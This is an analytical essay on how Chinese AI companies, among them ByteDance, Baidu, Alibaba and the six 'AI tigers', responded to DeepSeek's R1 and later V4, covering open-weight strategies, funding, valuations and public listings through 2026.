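On 13 February 2025, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told all staff that the company had been slow to respond to AI. He said leading AI startups had begun work between 2018 and 2021, but ByteDance did not discuss models such as GPT in its half-yearly technical review until 2023. He pointed out that R1's long chains of reasoning were not an industry first, and said ByteDance could have achieved similar results sooner if it had paid more attention. Lv reported the speech in *ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (2025).

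Liang Rubo's speech came just over two weeks after DeepSeek passed ByteDance's Doubao to become the most-used Chinese chatbot. He told staff to pursue the upper limits of "intelligence" in 2025 instead of chasing daily users for any one product. He did not promise to open Doubao's models. ByteDance also hired Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, to lead its basic research.

ByteDance has since published useful work, including the programming model Seed-Coder, a set of test questions called SuperGPQA, and UI-TARS-1.5, which interprets what is on a computer screen. Hugging Face describes this as a company that competes mainly through its products releasing work selectively. ByteDance kept the models behind Doubao closed.

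Doubao recovered anyway, passing 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to Hugging Face. Reuters called it China's most widely used AI app in *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (2026), published in The News. According to the same Reuters story in The Jakarta Post (2026), ByteDance timed version 2.0 for just before the Lunar New Year, probably to avoid a repeat of 2025, when DeepSeek caught both ByteDance and Alibaba off guard.

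Money is part of the explanation. Caixin Global (2026) reported that ByteDance budgeted nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for AI in 2026, more than half of it for chips. That is more than the yearly average of Alibaba's original plan. R1 changed ByteDance's research priorities and perhaps its budget, but hardly changed its policy on weights. ByteDance's case also weakens a prediction by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told Waves in 2024 that large technology companies might not be suited to the future of AI because of their high costs and top-down management.

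### Did R1 cause the move to open weights?

Much of China's development of open models predates R1. By late February 2025, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Qwen, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China's e-commerce giant ramps up AI investment to innovate business landscape* (2025). They can't have made most of those in the five weeks after R1's release. DeepSeek itself built four of R1's six smaller versions on Qwen and the other two on Meta's Llama, so part of R1's success depended on Alibaba's earlier decision to publish Qwen.

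In 2024, the same companies responded to an earlier open model from DeepSeek with a price war. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 with open weights and charged 1 yuan per million tokens. Alibaba then cut some of its prices by up to 97%, and Baidu and Tencent followed, according to Reuters in Deutsche Welle (2025). Baidu kept Ernie closed, so a cheap, open competitor was not enough to change Li's mind. The difference in January 2025 was DeepSeek's enormous number of users, which fits Li's explanation that openness helps adoption.

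The best data on what happened next comes from Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026):

- Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.
- ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as much as the year before.
- Open releases from Chinese companies became noticeably more frequent between February and July 2025.
- Among models less than a year old, those from China had more downloads than those from any other country.

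Hugging Face's figures count repositories, which are separate pages on its site, and one family of models can have many. Hugging Face gives no starting numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, so an eightfold rise could mean from 5 to 40 or from 50 to 400. A minor tool counts as much as a flagship model, so ByteDance can appear to have embraced openness while keeping Doubao's models closed. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in showing that more companies are sharing models, because its business depends on it.

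Hugging Face calls R1 a turning point and says Chinese AI was largely centered on closed models before it. But it also says companies arrived at similar strategies without coordinating because they faced the same limits on computing power, cost and regulation. Those limits existed before R1 and would have pushed some companies toward openness anyway.

R1's influence on decisions to open weights differed from company to company. The evidence is strongest for Baidu, whose chief executive named DeepSeek as a reason. Baidu announced the change within four weeks of R1's release, and its count of open releases had started at zero. Alibaba's open-weight policy predated R1, though R1 may have encouraged it to publish more. Tencent and ByteDance probably released more because of R1, but only the timing supports this. Moonshot AI also moved toward open weights in 2025.

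In February 2026, Hugging Face expected openness to remain the dominant approach in China for the near future. By late April, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) described a recent trend of Chinese labs moving away from it. ChinaTalk's explanation was that Chinese AI companies have far less investment to draw on than American ones and need revenue sooner. Tencent, which has other income, released Hy3 Preview with open weights that same month.

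### 36Kr's reassessment when V4 appeared

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, in a large Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a smaller, cheaper one called Flash. According to Fortune (2026), the company said Pro's performance rivaled the best closed models. Its technical report, however, put V4 three to six months behind the leading models. ChinaTalk suspected the gap was wider, but judged V4 the best Chinese open model.

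For 36Kr, the reporter Zhou Xinyu used the occasion to declare a "post-DeepSeek era". Song had presented DeepSeek in early 2025 as proof that China's AI industry could sustain itself. Zhou, in the passages that ChinaTalk translated, described a company with serious problems:

- DeepSeek suffered a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. One insider said that staff disagreed about the direction of training and found it hard to carry out some of Liang Wenfeng's demands.
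- A lack of computing power and cash led DeepSeek to postpone training a model that could generate images or other media.
- In mid-April 2026 it opened itself to outside investors, because it needed money for larger models and for keeping and hiring staff. Liang had earlier refused to give one large company a 20% stake.

An employee of Alibaba's Qwen team told Zhou that "the golden age of nonprofit AI development is over". Zhou still credited DeepSeek with changing how other Chinese labs work. Several had copied its flat hierarchy, its preference for young researchers and its open research culture.

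This is real reporting, with details that DeepSeek had not announced, but the sources are anonymous and at least one worked for a competitor. ChinaTalk repeats the account of the failed training run without independent evidence. It concluded that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, which fits Zhou's account if the attempt to switch caused the delay and DeepSeek then returned to Nvidia for the final run.

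"Post-DeepSeek" is a fair label for the market, where Doubao had more users and several companies now offered strong open models, but it is less apt for the technology. In KrASIA's *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits?*, a practitioner placed V4 Pro at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6, mid-range American models, for less than a quarter of the price of the leading American models. The practitioner said its real strengths were cost and openness, because no American company could cut off the supply. Cost and openness had also been R1's main attractions fifteen months earlier.

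Neither safety nor the misuse of open weights comes up in Song's argument about costs, Deng's outline of Tencent's planned releases or the translated passages of Zhou's article. In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek does acknowledge that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards. A developer can correct a closed model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that others have already downloaded.

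## The AI tigers before and after R1

36Kr reported on the six tigers' difficulties months before R1. One reporter, Zhou Xinyu, wrote the 2024 report on their retreat from pre-training, the January 2025 interview with 01.AI's founder, and the two main articles published after R1 about the tigers. The coverage therefore relies heavily on one person's contacts, many of them anonymous.

### Trouble before R1

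In late 2024, Zhou reported that two of the six tigers had cut back their pre-training teams and moved toward applications. 36Kr didn't name them. According to KrASIA's English version, a typical tiger was then worth about 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and had raised about 5 billion yuan ($700 million) in its latest funding round. Elon Musk reportedly estimated that the chips to train GPT-5 would cost more than $700 million, so a tiger that tried to match it would spend an entire round on hardware.

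Income was falling too. An account manager at an AI company told Zhou that most such companies had lost half their revenue from business customers in the first half of 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 set off the price war. Free models made this worse. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V2.5 had roughly caught up with GPT-4, and customers who used to pay for access were building on them instead. In 2023, after Meta released Llama 2, one client had already cut its offer to a tiger to a tenth of the original price.

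Consumer apps were not an easy alternative, because gaining users was expensive. Moonshot AI reportedly paid about 30 yuan for each user it gained through advertising on the video site Bilibili, and ByteDance paid nearly twice that for Doubao. At Moonshot's rate, ten million users would cost about 300 million yuan, and they might not stay.

The English text contains at least one mistake. It says one of the two companies "plans to go public" in mid-2024, but also discusses events from September 2024. It also cites several sources who said one company earned most of its 2024 revenue from an AI productivity tool sold abroad. That sounds like 01.AI, which sold a tool called PopAi overseas, but 01.AI's founder later put the share of such tools at only 20–30%. Either Zhou's sources meant another company or they had the proportions wrong.

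### Kai-Fu Lee's explanation

Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI and also runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. On 6 January 2025, a rumor spread online that Alibaba, one of 01.AI's main investors, had bought the startup's pre-training and infrastructure teams. Lee denied it that evening and spoke to Zhou the next day, 13 days before R1 came out.

Lee gave three reasons for the restructuring in the interview, which appeared in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*:

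- Ever-larger models cost more and improve less, so only the largest technology companies can afford to train them.
- Very large models are still useful as "teachers" that generate training data for smaller ones. Alibaba could train the teacher in a joint laboratory, and 01.AI could build small, fast models for particular industries.
- 2025 would decide which model companies could make money. 01.AI had earned more than 100 million yuan ($14 million) in 2024, about 70% of it from businesses, and needed applications that paid for themselves.

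Lee said 01.AI would not train any model larger than its existing Yi-Lightning. It would also turn its gaming and other businesses into separate companies that could raise their own money.

Lee also answered a second rumor, saying that 01.AI rented its computing power and so had no chips to sell. But he confirmed that 01.AI had told both teams about their reassignment in mid-December. Alibaba's Tongyi division, which develops Qwen, then made offers to the pre-training staff, and Alibaba Cloud took in the infrastructure team. When Zhou asked whether people could have chosen to stay, Lee declined to go into details. There is no evidence of a sale, but the rumor was largely right about where the staff went.

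Lee also contradicted himself about scaling. He cited a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that scaling might have reached its limits, but later in the interview he said 01.AI's decision wasn't based on doubts about scaling.

Lee's claim that only giants could bear the cost of training a very large model was already too strong. DeepSeek had released V3 twelve days before the interview, and its final training run cost about $5.6 million, equal to 40% of 01.AI's revenue for the year. That figure leaves out other costs, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, but the company was still far smaller than Alibaba.

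### How R1 added to the pressure

In a 21 February 2025 article for Intelligent Emergence, Zhou described two ways R1 was hurting the tigers, one through their customers and the other through their investors.

A tiger with a closed model sells access to it or installs it on customers' servers. As Song argued about OpenAI, a free model of similar quality removes most of the reason to pay. The seller can then charge extra only for what the free model lacks, such as support or knowledge of an industry. Zhou's 2024 report shows that this was happening before R1. R1 extended it to reasoning models, the newest and most valuable kind.

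The second mechanism concerns the tigers' valuations. Investors had valued them at billions of dollars partly because few teams had the money and skill to train a leading model. R1's inexpensive reinforcement learning suggested that this advantage was worth less than investors had assumed, which made it harder to justify a high valuation based on past spending. But DeepSeek had published its method, so the tigers could now build reasoning models cheaply too, which could help them stay competitive.

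The two companies Zhou used as examples reacted differently. StepFun published the weights of Step-Video-T2V, a 30-billion-parameter text-to-video model, and Step-Audio, a 130-billion-parameter speech model. Neither model competed directly with R1, which handles only text. MiniMax cut the team that sold its models to businesses and put R1 in its own assistant. Both responses fit the first mechanism because they moved the companies away from selling access to a closed text model.

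StepFun also claimed that Open-Reasoner-Zero, its open reproduction of the R1-Zero training method, was 25 times as efficient as R1-Zero. The project's paper claims only that the 32-billion-parameter version beat DeepSeek's result on three benchmarks after a tenth of the training steps. That result came from a 32-billion-parameter experiment that DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen, not from the 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero.

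Even the tenfold figure is a ratio of training steps, not computing power. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 512 answers, and a team that generates more per step can finish in fewer steps without saving any computation. StepFun showed that others could reproduce the method, which mattered more for the tigers than the exact ratio.

### The return in mid-2025

In August 2025, Zhou looked back on what 36Kr called nearly half a year of quiet. The English version, KrASIA's *China's “AI tigers” return to the ring*, describes internal reorganizations and departures after V3 and R1. By early July, 41% of the tigers' staff on the job platform Maimai had marked themselves as open to new opportunities. We can't tell how unusual this was without the same figure for other technology companies or for the tigers before R1. Calling the period quiet is an exaggeration, since StepFun had released two large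 models in February.

Moonshot had the worst timing. It had been working on its main model, Kimi K2, since late 2024 and released an intermediate one, Kimi K1.5, on the same day as R1. 36Kr called that version regrettable. According to KrASIA's text, Moonshot "scrambled" to release it after DeepSeek got there first. Moonshot may have brought the launch forward, but because the two models came out on the same day, it must have started work on K1.5 before R1's release.

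The tigers' new models arrived within about two months:

- **MiniMax** released M1, an open reasoning model that could handle long texts, in June, along with a popular video model, Hailuo 2.
- **Moonshot** released Kimi K2 in July, with a focus on programming and on using software tools.
- **StepFun** released Step-3, which reasons about images as well as text, on 25 July.
- **Zhipu** released GLM-4.5, aimed at many of the same programming tasks as K2, on 28 July.

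All four had open weights. Zhou reported that publishing weights and detailed technical reports had become standard since DeepSeek's breakthrough. A developer at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai said the commercial reason was that developers are a model's first users and can find and try an open model immediately.

Kimi K2 shows how closely the tigers now followed DeepSeek's approach. Moonshot charged 16 yuan per million output tokens, the same as R1 and about 85% less than Claude 4 Sonnet. It also took a technical risk by using Muon, a new optimizer, which is the procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon reportedly needed only 52% of the computation of the usual method, but developers had used it only on small models. Moonshot made it work for a model with about a trillion parameters, according to 36Kr's Deng Yongyi in KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2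 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment?"* Deng also noted that K2's answers could be wordy and that its code was not as good as Claude's.

Zhou's account of the rivalry between Moonshot and Zhipu relies mostly on unnamed sources. A Zhipu employee described colleagues watching Alibaba's latest Qwen release in fear of becoming "the punchline". An industry insider said that Zhipu had planned GLM-4.5 as China's answer to Claude 4 and learned K2's technical details only on release day. Zhipu then reportedly sped up its last month of training. Outsiders can't check this account, but they can check the releases and some of the usage data. On 28 July, K2 ranked sixth by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. Zhipu's own ranking put GLM-4.5 ahead of Qwen 3.

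Baichuan and 01.AI were missing from this round. Deng described Baichuan as building for healthcare and said that 01.AI had left foundation model research entirely. In January, Lee's plan had still included training smaller models. Zhou concluded that four of the six tigers were competing again and could survive at least for now, but expected more eliminations.

### Did the tigers collapse?

In March 2025, Lee predicted that China's AI sector would consolidate around three model developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and said DeepSeek had the most momentum. He also said investors were moving from expensive foundation models to applications, according to TechNode. Lee had an interest in this view because he had just moved his own company toward applications.

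Much of the forecast had proved wrong by late 2026. Four of the tigers were still developing general models, and investors valued them far more highly than they had before R1.

| | Direction in mid-2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Businesses and government | Listed 8 January; worth about $66 billion in September |
| MiniMax | Video, images and sound | Listed 9 January; worth nearly HK$150 billion ($19 billion) in June |
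| Moonshot AI | Programming and agents | Valued at about $50 billion; seeking a Hong Kong listing |
| StepFun | Video, images and sound | Valued at up to $12 billion before a planned Hong Kong listing |
| Baichuan | Healthcare | Out of the race in general models |
| 01.AI | Business applications | Out of the race in general models |

Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion ($556 million) in its Hong Kong listing, and MiniMax raised HK$4.82 billion ($616 million) a day later. By 20 April, Zhipu's shares had risen to 8.4 times their listing price and MiniMax's to 5.5 times. Lin reported in *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* that Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan ($106 million), and MiniMax's rose 159% to $79 million.

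The share prices are weak evidence that these businesses can last. Zhipu was worth $66 billion in September (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026), more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. MiniMax depends heavily on Alibaba, one of the giants that Lee expected to win. Alibaba held 12.5% of MiniMax after the listing and sold it $54.9 million of services in the first nine months of 2025, equal to about 70% of MiniMax's revenue for the whole year.

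StepFun raised more than 20 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, most of it in a single round in May. In August 2025, 36Kr reported that its chief executive, Jiang Daxin, was aiming for annual revenue of 1 billion yuan, but the company's revenue that year was nearly 500 million. It expected about 1.2 billion in 2026, according to both figures' source, *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技). StepFun now concentrates on putting its models into phones and cars. It says they run on more than 42 million devices, where manufacturers can't replace them as easily as developers can switch to a cheaper online model.

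### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot's recovery is the strongest evidence against Lee's forecast. On 16 July 2026, it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot said K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then one of the most powerful public models, and clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena.AI independently ranked K3 first. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers had expected a Chinese company to need at least six more months to get that close.

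The next day, TSMC fell 7% despite strong profits, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down 1.2% in early afternoon trading, compared with nearly 17% on the day of the DeepSeek shock. Chip shares were already falling before K3 appeared, so it is unclear how much of the decline Moonshot caused.

Zhipu's fall of almost 30% is easier to connect with K3, because Zhipu and K3's developer sell competing models. Zhou's first mechanism therefore also applies among the tigers, since a strong open model from one threatens the others' sales. But Zhipu had recovered by September, when its value was slightly above the nearly HK$500 billion ($64 billion) that *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, had given in June.

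K3 also shows the limits of that mechanism. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, almost seven times K2's price and about 17 times what DeepSeek charged for V4, and demand still strained Moonshot's computing capacity. A company can evidently give away a model's weights and charge a high price for running it, at least while the model is among the best and few others have the hardware to host it. Moonshot was also negotiating for a share of the revenue if Microsoft, Amazon and Google offered Kimi on their clouds, whereas DeepSeek had let cloud companies use R1 for free.

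Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, roughly a year's income at the current rate, reached $300 million in June 2026, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). A funding round then valued the company at more than $30 billion, and a later estimate was about $50 billion, some 18 times the typical tiger's value in late 2024. Doubts about high valuations therefore did not keep investors away for long.

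Lee's three companies did lead the consumer market. In March 2026, the three AI apps with the most monthly users in China were ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, according to QuestMobile figures in the DoNews column. Among developers, the five most-used models on OpenRouter in mid-July came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, which included only one of Lee's three. Lee was right that startups would struggle to compete with the giants for consumers, but wrong to think that this would leave room for only three model developers. Liang Wenfeng's guess in 2024, that two or three of the six might survive, was closer.

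The remaining tigers still need a great deal of outside money. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reported that Moonshot had applied for a listing after replacing its overseas holding structure to satisfy Chinese regulators. It hoped to raise $3 billion and aimed to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). On 3 November, however, Reuters' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that China's securities regulator had told banks to pause new listings until markets recovered. Moonshot needs regulatory approval to list, so the pause could delay its plans. Zhipu and MiniMax had raised their money ten months earlier.
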